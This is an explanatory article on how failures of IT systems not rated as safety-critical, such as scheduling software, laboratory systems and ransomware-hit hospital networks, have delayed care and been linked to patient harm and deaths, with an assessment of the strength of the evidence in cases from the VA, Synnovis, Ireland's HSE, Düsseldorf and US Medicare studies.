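# Physical and medical harm from automated IT systems that were not rated as safety-critical

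## What counts as harm from non-safety IT

Some computers in hospitals, emergency call centres, pipelines and factories control equipment that can injure people, and engineers design and test them with that in mind. The rest handle appointments, invoices, email, passwords and software updates, and the organisations that run them mostly plan for their failure as a loss of time and money. Yet failures of these systems have delayed treatment, blocked emergency calls and stopped physical equipment, and investigators have linked a few of these failures to deaths.

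One such failure happened in Columbus, Ohio, in spring 2022, when the local hospital system of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to US military veterans, was moving to a new electronic health record. A patient with a history of suicide attempts and inhalant use had recently returned to care, then missed an appointment with a psychologist. An assistant marked the appointment as a no-show. The software should then have sent the patient's details to a queue that prompts schedulers to keep trying, but it never did. VA rules required three phone calls on separate days and a letter. Staff made two calls, both on the day of the appointment, and posted the letter. Six weeks later the patient died of an accidental overdose. *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General, describes the case and concludes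 that the missing contact attempts "may have contributed" to the patient's relapse and death.

### IT, OT and the ratings people give them

Information technology (IT) means computers and networks that handle information, such as records, billing, email and logins. Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and generators. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), NIST, the US standards institute, also counts a building's ventilation and the card readers that unlock its doors as OT.

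A safety function is meant to prevent injury or bring equipment to a safe state. In a refinery or chemical plant, it typically consists of sensors, a logic unit and actuators that shut the process down when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept these parts physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls could not disable them, though some modern designs let the two systems communicate.

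A consequence rating is the level of harm that an organisation or rule assigns to a system's failure or to a change made to the system. Often the rating is unwritten and shows only in how people treat the system. NIST's comparison of typical IT and OT gives "a delay of business operations" as the main risk of an IT failure, while its list for OT includes loss of life. IT staff can therefore reboot a machine that misbehaves, tolerate some downtime, and let tools install software changes automatically. OT engineers test each change thoroughly, introduce it in increments, and schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles of operational technology cyber security* (2024), which agencies from eight other countries co-signed, says that leaders of corporate IT pursue rapid development "without concern of threat to life".

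The distinction between IT and operational technology (OT) is probably a fair description of how people manage IT, but it is an incomplete guide to what IT failures can do. It depends on what a computer is connected to, and the Columbus queue wasn't connected to anything dangerous. The queue affected the patient through a scheduler who would have made a phone call. A lost laboratory result or a misdirected order works the same way, through a doctor or nurse who doesn't learn something in time, so a rule that sorts systems by their contact with machinery will class all such systems as harmless.

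A service has a dependency when it cannot work without another system. A fallback is the manual or alternative way of working that staff use when a system is unavailable, such as keeping paper charts, making a phone call or turning a valve by hand. A fallback helps only if someone knows to start it. The Columbus schedulers could have worked from a handwritten list if they had known that the queue was dropping people. An administrator first reported the fault to the vendor eight days after the patient died, and the vendor recorded it as fixed about ten weeks later.

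### How office networks and plant networks joined up

Engineers usually describe the relation between IT and OT with the Purdue model, a layered scheme from Purdue University in the early 1990s. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and Level 1 the controllers that drive them. Level 2 supervises a single process or production line, and Level 3 a whole site. IT begins above that, with the site's business network at Level 4 and corporate data centres and services at Level 5. The most important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. Operators once protected the plant by allowing few or no connections across it, an arrangement called an "air gap". According to *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, from the security training organisation SANS, the model's creators never intended it as a security design, and the air gap rarely exists any more. Operators now use firewalls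 at the boundary instead, often with a buffer network between them where traffic from either side has to stop.

Most of the reasons for closing the gap between OT and IT were sensible. OT used to run on specialised hardware with its own communication protocols, and cheap standard networking replaced much of that. Remote access lets an engineer check a distant pump without driving to it, and SANS credits such access with lowering labour costs and response times. Production data also became useful to the business for billing, spotting trends and tuning the process. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners issued in 2026, adds predictive maintenance to the list.

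Shared administration is harder to see on a network diagram. Many companies manage accounts and permissions through Microsoft's Active Directory, and some put the plant's accounts in the same overall structure (a "forest") as the office's. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the separation between the two networks may then be weaker than it looks. In another of its examples, the plant's servers are virtual machines managed through corporate accounts. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, locks up the corporate network. The plant is not attacked and its servers keep running, but nobody can log in to manage them. The same problem arises when office accounts control the plant's backups or the firewall between the plant and the office. The directorate's rule is that nobody should administer a more critical environment from a less critical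 one.

A plant can also have smaller dependencies on IT, such as a software licence that a critical component can renew only over the internet. A safety function can also spread the effects of an IT failure while working as designed. NIST notes that losing network communications may trigger a fail-safe shutdown. Such a shutdown hurts nobody at the plant but leaves the people who need its water or power without it.

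Before operators add any connection, NCSC wants them to ask whether "a business system outage" could "cause an OT process to shut down", and whether staff have a tested procedure for carrying on by hand. Agencies were still recommending the question in 2026, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that many operators had never answered it.

### Four kinds of decision

Calling all of these cases "IT failures" hides differences in who or what decided something, and when. The cases contain four kinds of decision:

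1. Software applies a change automatically, with no person approving that change on that machine. Security updates are the commonest example. There is a good argument for the practice, since NIST counts unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have, and waiting for a person leaves the hole open.
2. Someone fixes a rule or setting in advance, and the system then applies it to every case that comes along. The Columbus routing fault belongs here, and so does a firewall rule.
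3. Someone rates a system or a change, and the rating decides how much checking the change gets.
4. The state of the IT forces a person to decide. A manager cancels operations because the laboratory system is down, or stops a plant that might be perfectly sound because nobody can tell whether it is.

Software that follows fixed rules causes harm by repeating the same error, with no person making the decision each time. Before Columbus, the VA had installed the same record software in Spokane, Washington, where it lost more than 11,000 clinical orders by sending them to an "unknown queue". Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports the inspector general's finding that this directly harmed at least 149 veterans.

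Ratings are the least visible of the four, because people make them long before anything goes wrong. People base some ratings on formal rules and the rest on habit. One example from the pipeline industry is *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation* (Garton, 2019), which rates each Purdue level for risk and "material impact". It rates Levels 0 and 1 as critical because of safety. It rates corporate IT, at Level 4, as low on both counts and attributes the low risk to the maturity of IT controls.

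That reason is odd, because mature controls make a failure less likely but not less severe. The method also rates a system by its position in the network, regardless of what depends on it. Garton worked for a pipeline company and wrote the paper for a National Petroleum Council study. The Council published it without endorsing it, so it shows how one practitioner reasoned, not what the industry believed. Still, eighteen months later, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel line after criminals attacked its business network.

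The Colonial shutdown was a decision of the fourth kind, made under pressure. The Australian Signals Directorate lists questions that managers in that position face and wants them to settle beforehand, such as whether to send staff to a site whose safety depends on software that an intruder may have altered, and whether backups can be trusted if the intruder had been on the network for some time. These questions are hard to answer during an incident, and shutting everything down is often the only choice a manager can defend.

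Ransomware attacks are crimes, and the people who commit them are responsible for them. They belong with the other cases because the harm also depends on how the victims had rated the affected systems, what they had connected to them, and whether they had backups that would still work. An attacker who encrypts a billing server does more harm if anything besides billing needs it. Attackers are also likely to get in through the office network, since it carries email and web browsing. The systems with the lowest consequence ratings are therefore often the most exposed to attack, so a low rating is a poor reason to let something important depend on them.

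### Grades of evidence

Claims about harm from IT range from coroners' findings to headlines about chaos, so they need sorting by strength of evidence before anyone adds them up. The best evidence that an individual was harmed is an investigation's finding that an IT failure was a contributing factor, meaning that it helped cause the harm but was not the only cause. Such a finding comes from someone who had access to the records and examined that person's case. An investigation made such a finding about a death that followed the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company serving London hospitals.

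So does Columbus, though a little less firmly than the title of the inspectors' report suggests. According to the title, the scheduling error contributed to the death, but VA OIG found only that the lack of contact "may have" done so. It also faulted the clinical care, including a nurse practitioner who did not take a full mental health history. It is hard to know whether more calls would have reached the patient. A year earlier, staff had phoned, written and tried a home visit without success, and a further call and letter about a different missed appointment went out eleven days before the death. An investigation can establish that the safeguard failed, but what would have happened if it had worked is a matter of judgement.

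Staff warnings and press accounts are reasons to investigate, but they are not enough for this grade by themselves. *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* (Donovan Smith and Butler, December 2025) reported that some medical staff were still describing serious problems with the VA's new record system. The newspaper also attributed the death of another Ohio veteran to an error in the system that lost a prescription. That may well be right, but an inquiry that had examined the medical record and published its reasoning would carry more weight.

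Other evidence of harm is statistical. Researchers compare patients who were in hospital during a failure with similar patients at other times or in other places, and look for extra deaths or complications. Suppose 3 in every 100 patients with some condition normally die in hospital, but 40 out of 1,000 die during an outage, ten more than expected. Nobody can identify which ten deaths were extra, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25. With 10,000 patients and 400 deaths against an expected 300, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A short outage at a single hospital rarely affects enough patients to settle the question. The comparison must also be fair. If ambulances took the milder cases elsewhere during the outage, the hospital's death rate would rise even if every patient inside got the usual care.

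The weakest grade is disruption with no documented injury, such as cancelled appointments, calls that failed to connect, or an idle plant. Disruption matters in its own right and shows that people really depended on the system, but it is not evidence that anyone was hurt. The absence of a documented injury shows that everyone was fine only if somebody looked for injuries, which takes more effort than counting cancelled appointments. For example, the Columbus death certificate lists a heart arrhythmia brought on by an inhalant, and the hospital learned of the death from a funeral home. Staff connected the death to the queue when they reviewed the patients affected by the fault.

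## When hospital laboratory and record systems stop

A hospital blood test depends on computers at nearly every step. A doctor orders the test in the hospital's record system, which prints a barcoded label linking the tube to one patient. In the laboratory, an analyser (the machine that measures the sample) reads the barcode and looks up the order in the laboratory's information system. That system then sends the result to the patient's record. If the result is dangerously high or low, the laboratory alerts a doctor straight away.

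Any of these links can break while the analyser still works. Without the barcode, staff have to identify the patient from handwriting on the tube. If the order is missing, they don't know which tests to run or how urgent they are. If the analyser loses its link to the information system, someone has to enter each sample by hand and copy down the reading. If results can't leave the laboratory electronically, a doctor who has heard nothing can't tell whether the result was normal, is late, or was never produced.

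Transfusion needs a further step, because the wrong type of blood can kill. The laboratory finds the patient's blood group and then cross-matches, checking the patient's blood against the donor's. Staff can do this by hand, but more slowly. When they don't know a patient's type, O negative, the "universal" type, is the safest choice, according to a chief nurse quoted in BBC News' *Blood test delays continue after cyber attack*. Men, and women past child-bearing age, can have O positive instead.

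### Working on paper

Hospitals have downtime procedures for working without computers. Staff order tests on paper forms, runners carry samples and results, and laboratory staff phone through urgent results. This works, but it is slow. Suppose a laboratory handles 10,000 samples a day, and identifying each sample, copying out its result and passing it on by hand takes five minutes longer than usual. The extra work comes to more than 800 hours a day, or about 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Few laboratories could find that many trained people at short notice, so they do fewer tests.

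The fallback may also depend on the network that has failed. When Ireland's public health service lost its computers in a 2021 cyberattack, it also lost email and its networked telephones. Staff used mobiles, analogue lines, fax machines and face-to-face meetings instead, according to PwC's review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, collected other examples, including failures of pagers, networked blood fridges and the pneumatic tubes that carry samples to the laboratory. Several of its examples came from social media and are hard to check. At a hospital in Dax, France, the sterilisation service lost its digital tracking and could not verify that equipment was sterile, which led to cancelled operations.

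### The Synnovis attack

Synnovis is a partnership between SYNLAB, a European diagnostics company, and two large London hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital. It tests blood for both trusts and for GPs (family doctors) in six boroughs of south-east London. On 3 June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin encrypted Synnovis' files. The group said it had demanded $50 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Synnovis' *Update on Cyber Incident* (2024) says the attack affected almost all the company's IT, from how analysers identified samples to how results were sent. SYNLAB's *Cyber Attack Update* (2024) reports that more than 60 interconnected systems had to be rebuilt.

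The day after the attack, NHS England's *NHS London statement on Synnovis ransomware cyber attack* (2024) said the health service had "tried and tested business continuity plans for instances like this". The plans included mutual aid, in which other hospitals and laboratories take on some of the work. This helped, but it fell far short of replacing the lost laboratories. NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) put pathology capacity in south-east London at about 10% of normal in the first week, 30% in the second and 54% in the fourth and fifth.

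GPs fared worse. The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack* quotes an email in which Synnovis told them it could process up to 400 of their samples a day, compared with about 10,000 normally. It had about 8,000 samples in its fridges and expected to throw most of them away because they would have degraded. It had run about 3,000 full blood counts but could not send the results electronically, so it reported those outside critical limits by phone.

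Synnovis could not track the unprocessed samples either. BBC News reported that it told doctors who were worried about a patient to take the blood again and mark the new tube "critical". A GP who heard nothing therefore could not tell whether the patient was healthy or the sample was spoiling in a fridge, and had to take more blood to find out.

By late September the two trusts had postponed 1,710 elective procedures and 10,152 outpatient appointments, according to unvalidated figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). In the first five weeks, they postponed 144 cancer procedures and diverted 144 donor organs to other trusts, where other patients could presumably receive them.

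Operations recovered much sooner than appointments. By 7 July, the trusts had postponed about 96% of the procedures they would postpone in total, but only about 62% of the appointments. The laboratories were still at roughly half capacity, so the most likely explanation is that staff prioritised tests for surgical patients and other hospitals took some of the operations.

The attack reduced blood supplies well beyond London. Hospitals that could not match blood at the usual rate had to give O-type blood instead. About 15% of hospital orders were already for O negative, though 8% of people have that type, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *O positive and O negative donors asked to urgently book appointments* (2024), an appeal to donors a week after the attack. Its letter to hospitals on 25 July, *Group O Red Cell Shortage* (2024), says that O negative stocks had fallen below two days'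 supply and that the London hospitals had needed an extra 1.7 days' worth because of the attack. The letter also lists the weather and empty appointments at donor centres as causes, but 1.7 days is a large amount when the threshold for an alert is two.

The letter told hospitals to postpone non-urgent major surgery in anaemic patients until doctors had diagnosed and treated the anaemia. The ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company, had helped to change the rules for surgery at hospitals that may never have sent it a sample and were very unlikely to have listed it as a dependency. The transfusion systems were among the last clinical systems to come back. Sixteen weeks after the attack, NHS England still described their return as "expected" soon.

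### Counting the injured

The first official count of injuries came in November 2024. The local NHS board had linked 498 incidents to the attack and graded 114 as low harm and five as moderate, according to Digital Health News' *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024). It had found no severe harm, but 91 events were still under review. In January 2025 Bloomberg obtained NHS data showing two severe cases, 11 moderate and more than 120 low. The latest count, in The Independent's *170 patients harmed as a result of cyber attack*, draws on 2025 reporting by the Health Service Journal. It lists nearly 600 incidents, about 170 of which harmed patients, with one case severe and 14 moderate.

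The number of severe cases fell from two to one, perhaps because reviewers regraded a case or because the two sets of data covered different organisations. The NHS classes harm as severe if, for example, it is permanent or could shorten the patient's life. All three counts depend on someone noticing an injury and connecting it to the attack. A patient who missed a routine blood test in June and learned the following spring that they had kidney disease might well not appear in any of them.

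None of the counts listed a death, but in June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reported that the hospital's safety investigation had found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack. According to the Bloomberg report, no health officials were previously known to have publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

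The investigation's finding is good evidence, but the hospital was investigating itself and released only a few sentences. It did not say what the other factors were, according to Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* (2025). Any of them might have mattered more than the wait. The hospital also withheld the patient's age and the date of death. A coroner's inquest could answer some of these questions, but no inquest finding on the death seems to be public.

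### A birth at Springhill Medical Center

The evidence about an earlier death in Alabama is weaker, although far more details are public. Ransomware struck Springhill Medical Center in Mobile on 8 July 2019, and the hospital declined to pay. Its systems were down for more than three weeks, according to Miliard's *Hospital ransomware attack led to infant's death, lawsuit alleges*. On 16 July a woman arrived to give birth. Her daughter was born the next day with the umbilical cord around her neck and severe brain damage. The child died nine months later.

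A fetal heart monitor records the baby's heart rate during labour, and a worrying trace can be a reason for an emergency caesarean. At Springhill the readings normally appeared in the delivery room and on a large screen at the nurses' station, but during the attack staff could not see them at the nurses' station. AALNC's *A Hospital Hit by Hackers, a Baby in Distress*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, mentions a paper strip from the monitor that showed the baby in distress. So the monitor was apparently still working, but fewer people could see its readings.

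The obstetrician texted the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the readout. She wrote "This was preventable" in another message, quoted from the Journal in *A Death Due to Ransomware* (Schneier, 2021).

The mother sued the hospital and the obstetrician. She alleged that the attack had kept the warning from the people who could have acted on it, that nobody had told her how serious the attack was, and that she would have gone elsewhere if she had known. The hospital denied wrongdoing and said any blame lay with the obstetrician, who it said had known which systems were down and still judged the delivery safe. The obstetrician denied causing the injuries. Claims Journal's *Suit Blames Baby's Death on Cyberattack at Alabama Hospital* (2021), an Associated Press report, sets out these positions.

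The two sides settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to start, so no court decided who was right. The terms are secret. *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, 2024) reported that a month later the mother's lawyers told the court that the hospital had not paid and was demanding new terms. The attack, the missing display and the baby's injuries are well documented, but the claim that the missing display led to the death remains an allegation. The obstetrician's texts support it, but she was a defendant, and a settlement doesn't establish what caused an injury.

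Even so, the case suggests how a system can be underrated. The screen at the nurses' station lets a second person notice what staff in the delivery room have missed. But it is easy to class as a convenience, because the monitor in the delivery room works without it and losing it does no harm at most births.

### How long recovery takes

PwC found that the attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, began on 18 March 2021, when a member of staff opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. The attackers spent eight weeks moving through the network, then set off their ransomware in the early hours of 14 May. The HSE switched off all its IT to contain the attack.

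That was a reasonable decision, but it also cut off systems that the attackers might never have reached. In *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*, Loretta O'Grady of Ireland's newborn screening laboratory describes how the laboratory's information system went down along with everything else linked to the same national site. The Stack reported that 31 of 54 acute hospitals across the country cancelled services. According to *Ransomware*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, radiotherapy stopped at five centres and 513 patients had their cancer treatment disrupted.

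Six days after the attack on the HSE, the attackers released the key that unlocked its files, although the government had refused to pay. Recovery was still slow. A month after the attack, engineers had decrypted about 47% of the servers and restored about half of the applications. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, they had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares this with an average of 70 days. Without the key, recovery would probably have taken considerably longer, and the HSE would probably have lost some data permanently, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

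PwC also found that the HSE had not prepared a list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not start with the most urgent work. Such a list rates each system by the consequences of losing it, and the HSE had to produce one during the emergency. The order of restoration probably matters a lot. *When all computers shut down*, a study of a teaching hospital that lost every computer system in an attack, found that clinical activity rose by 30% when the patient records and laboratory software returned, and by 50% when the imaging archive did. Other things were improving at the same time, so the software may not account for all of the increase.

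Whether a slow recovery injures anyone depends on the time to harm, which is the time between losing a service and the first injury that loss could cause. For a heavily bleeding patient who needs matched blood, it may be minutes. For a newborn with some of the disorders that screening detects, it is days, and for many cancers it is probably weeks. These times are all much shorter than the 130-day recovery, so patients' safety depended on paper, telephones and other hospitals for most of that period. Nobody can say how well those fallbacks protected patients, because Irish health executives said they had no figures on specific harms.

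## Ambulance diversion and what studies of hospital attacks measured

A hospital that loses its computers can pass some of its work to other hospitals, often starting with emergency patients. In an ambulance diversion, a hospital asks ambulance crews to take patients elsewhere. Hospitals did this long before ransomware, usually for a few hours when an emergency department was full. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports that a San Diego County hospital on diversion had to reassess the need for it every two hours. A computer failure can keep a hospital on diversion for weeks.

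Diversion makes the drive to hospital longer. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* gives the example of a heart attack patient who waits longer for treatment because the ambulance has to go to a more distant hospital. Diversion can also harm other patients, because an ambulance on a long journey can't answer the next call and the hospital that takes the extra patients becomes more crowded.

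*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times farther away for attacked rural hospitals than for attacked urban ones, in both distance and travel time. In the first week of an attack, emergency visits fell by 10% at the rural hospitals and 19% at the urban ones. The drop was perhaps smaller at rural hospitals because many patients had nowhere else to go.

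### Two diversions in autumn 2026

On 26 October 2026 a cyberattack hit the University of New Mexico Health System, which diverted ambulances to other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe for about two hours. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) cites local reports that an alert on employees' phones told them to switch off and unplug every desktop computer. The attackers claimed to have reached 36,000 machines. *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (EMS1, 2026) reports that hospital officials said the attack had hit only end-user devices and not the core servers. If they are right, disruption to end-user devices alone was enough to divert ambulances, though few hospitals would class a desktop computer as safety equipment.

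The health system runs New Mexico's only Level 1 trauma centre, the highest US grade for treating severe injuries. The diversion therefore left the state without an emergency department that could treat the most serious injuries, according to ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026), an Associated Press report. Someone badly hurt in Albuquerque during those two hours might have travelled no farther than usual but reached a hospital less able to treat them. The health system receives about 100,000 emergency visits a year, or roughly 23 every two hours, and only some of those patients come by ambulance. No statistical study could detect harm in so small a group, but an investigator could trace each patient.

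Monadnock Community Hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, has had a much longer outage. It detected network problems on 8 November 2026. The next day it stopped admitting incoming patients because its phones and internet were down (McLaughlin, *Phone, internet outages cause disruptions at Monadnock Community Hospital*, 2026). The hospital hoped to restore cancelled services by 30 November, but it missed that date and has not set another (McLaughlin, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*, 2026).

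On 3 December Monadnock was still on diversion. By then Cheshire Medical Center had asked ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). The outage at Monadnock had thus led a hospital that the attack had not hit to divert some patients too. It is too early to know how the patients in either state fared.

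### The death of a diverted patient in Düsseldorf

The best-known diversion happened in Germany in September 2020, when ransomware disabled the IT systems of Düsseldorf University Hospital and cut it off from the ambulance network. On 11 September an ambulance crew picked up a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. The hospital could not accept her, so the crew drove her to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. The Local reported that this delayed her treatment by an hour. She died shortly after arriving.

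The attackers had apparently hit the wrong victim. When police told them so, the attackers sent a key to unlock the servers, according to TechTarget. Even with the key, the hospital could work at no more than half its usual capacity while engineers decrypted its files.

A week after the death, the state justice ministry suggested that the delay had killed the woman, and observers called her death the first caused by ransomware. DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported both claims and put Wuppertal about 60 kilometres away, nearly twice the distance CCDCOE gave. Prosecutors in Cologne opened an investigation into negligent homicide.

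To hold the attackers responsible for the death, the prosecutors had to show that she would have lived if the Düsseldorf hospital had taken her. They consulted doctors, obtained an autopsy and went through the events minute by minute. The chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that she was already so ill when the ambulance picked her up that she would have died at any hospital. That account comes from a Wired story summarised in Vumetric's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020). In November 2020 the prosecutors confirmed to TechTarget that they had closed the homicide investigation.

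This is strong evidence about one patient, and it should have ended the use of her case as the standard example of a death by ransomware. But the introduction to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, published in September 2026, still cites news reports that delays from a cyberattack killed a woman in Germany, without mentioning the prosecutors' conclusion.

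The Düsseldorf finding does not show that an hour's delay is harmless. If a delay cut each patient's chance of survival from 30% to 20%, it would cause one extra death on average among ten such patients. A prosecutor could not prove in any of the ten cases that the delay was to blame, so the harm could be detected only in statistics.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The main statistical study is *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). The researchers built a database of ransomware attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021, using a threat-monitoring company's data, the breach reports that providers must file with the government, and news coverage. The database includes 74 attacks on a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked these attacks to hospitals' bills to Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and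 over.

The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found that ambulance arrivals fell by 26%.

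Deaths are hard to compare because a hospital that turns ambulances away treats a different mix of patients. In the working paper, the share of admissions for heart attacks, strokes and sepsis dropped by about 12% in the first week. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have influenced their admission. Their main result measures how losing IT affects those patients and excludes people in diverted ambulances.

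The researchers compared these patients with others discharged from the same hospitals in the previous five weeks. That comparison alone would be misleading, because someone who stays three weeks is much more likely to be in the hospital on any given day than someone who stays one night, and long-stay patients tend to be sicker. So they made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted the difference they found there.

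The online appendix to Neprash and colleagues shows that at the attacked hospitals, patients present on the day of the attack had about 40 more deaths per 1,000 than earlier patients. At the comparison hospitals, which were not attacked, the gap was about 28 per 1,000, so the attack can account only for the difference of 12 per 1,000. When the researchers also adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, the gap at the comparison hospitals disappeared and the excess at the attacked hospitals barely changed.

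They used two sets of comparison hospitals. One set was in the same state as the attacked hospital but in a different region, too far away to take its diverted patients. The other set was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. These later victims are useful comparisons because attacked hospitals differ from the rest (they are larger, for instance), while the timing of an attack looks close to random. However, most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so there were few in the early years.

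In the published version, deaths in hospital rose by 34% with the first set and 38% with the second. The working paper's estimates were lower, especially with the first set. Converted into deaths per 1,000 patients who were in hospital when the attack began, the four estimates are:

| Version | Comparison hospitals | Usual deaths per 1,000 | Extra deaths per 1,000 | 95% range for extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
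| Working paper | Same state, different region | 37 | 7.7 | −0.5 to 16 |
| Working paper | Attacked later | 34 | 12.3 | 3 to 22 |
| Published | Same state, different region, matched | 37 | 12.7 | 4 to 21 |
| Published | Attacked later | 36 | 14.0 | 5 to 23 |

The first row is the working paper's estimate of 0.77 percentage points (P = 0.07). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about seven times in 100, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of five in 100. The second row is the paper's estimate of 1.2 points, which easily meets that threshold.

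The first estimate probably grew between versions because the researchers changed the comparison group. The working paper used every eligible hospital in the state, while the published version used only hospitals similar to the attacked ones. Small, mostly rural "critical access" hospitals made up 28% of the full pool, 20% of the matched pool and 7% of the attacked hospitals. Matching is a good reason to prefer the later figure. But the estimate moved from 8 to 13 extra deaths when the comparison group changed, so "34 to 38%" is too exact, and the ranges in the table are a better guide to what the study established.

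Two other checks support the finding. In the working paper, the researchers looked separately at the 31 attacks for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, and found 13 to 19 extra deaths per 1,000. Deaths should rise with the severity of disruption if disruption is the cause. In the published appendix, leaving out two very large attacks lowered the estimates only slightly, to 11.5 and 12.6, although the result with the matched hospitals was then not statistically significant at the 5% level.

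The working paper also found a larger effect among Black patients, at 22 to 23 extra deaths per 1,000. It connects this with earlier research in which Black patients fared worse than white patients when hospitals were under strain.

Medicare bills can't show why any of these patients died. One plausible cause is a slow blood test, like the one investigators found in the Synnovis case. Another is disrupted imaging, since the attacked hospitals' revenue from outpatient scans fell by 44% in the first week.

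### Thirty days later

The working paper also counted deaths within 30 days of discharge but found no significant increase. It estimated 1.7 extra deaths per 1,000 compared with same-state hospitals and 2.9 compared with hospitals attacked later. The published abstract and appendix give effects only for deaths in hospital, so the 30-day figures rely on the working paper's looser comparison group.

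Normally, about 6% of patients died within 30 days and under 4% died in hospital, so the 30-day count evidently includes the hospital deaths. If an attack causes 8 to 12 extra hospital deaths per 1,000 patients, those deaths should also appear in the 30-day count.

The attacks may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway. That would still be harm, but much less life would have been lost than readers might infer from the headline figure. The attacks may also have changed where people died. A hospital without computers may struggle to arrange transfers to a hospice or nursing home, so some patients who would have died there die on the ward instead. This raises the hospital's death rate without shortening anyone's life.

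There may also be no real difference between the in-hospital and 30-day results. The 95% ranges for the 30-day estimates run from about −8 to 12 and from −8 to 13 extra deaths per 1,000, so they include both zero and the full in-hospital effect. The lack of a clear 30-day effect is therefore only weak evidence that the attacks were harmless, but it is a good reason to describe the finding as extra deaths in hospital rather than extra deaths overall.

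### The hospitals next door

Neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals turned away, according to the working paper. About 4% of US hospitals suffered an attack in those six years, but the attacks affected a quarter of hospital markets. Deaths did not rise detectably at the neighbouring hospitals, either among patients already there or among those who arrived in the first week.

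The published appendix repeats the test for patients who were already there. It estimates 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 across the attacked hospital's region and 0.3 at the nearest hospitals, neither distinguishable from zero. The regional estimate is fairly precise, and an increase of more than about four deaths per 1,000 is unlikely. The estimate for the nearest hospitals, which presumably took the most patients, is less precise, ranging from nine fewer deaths per 1,000 to nine more.

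Two studies from San Diego look less reassuring. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a health system there whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in a neighbouring system, comparing those four weeks with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by 35%, from 1,741 to 2,354. The typical wait for a treatment space rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left before a clinician saw them more than doubled, from 158 to 360. The county's hospitals spent a combined 47 hours a day on diversion, up from 27. The neighbouring system had gone on diversion at the start of the attack, much as Cheshire has done in New Hampshire.

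Confirmed strokes at the two departments rose from 22 to 47, presumably because the attack had disrupted several of the area's stroke centres. Even so, the typical stroke patient had a brain scan 18 minutes after arrival, compared with 19 before the attack, and clot-dissolving drugs came no later than usual. But both times are measured from arrival at the hospital, so they don't include any extra time patients spent in an ambulance.

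The second study, *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024), followed cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals. Before the attack, 4 of the 10 patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital survived with good brain function. During the attack, 1 of 22 did, and afterwards, 5 of 12.

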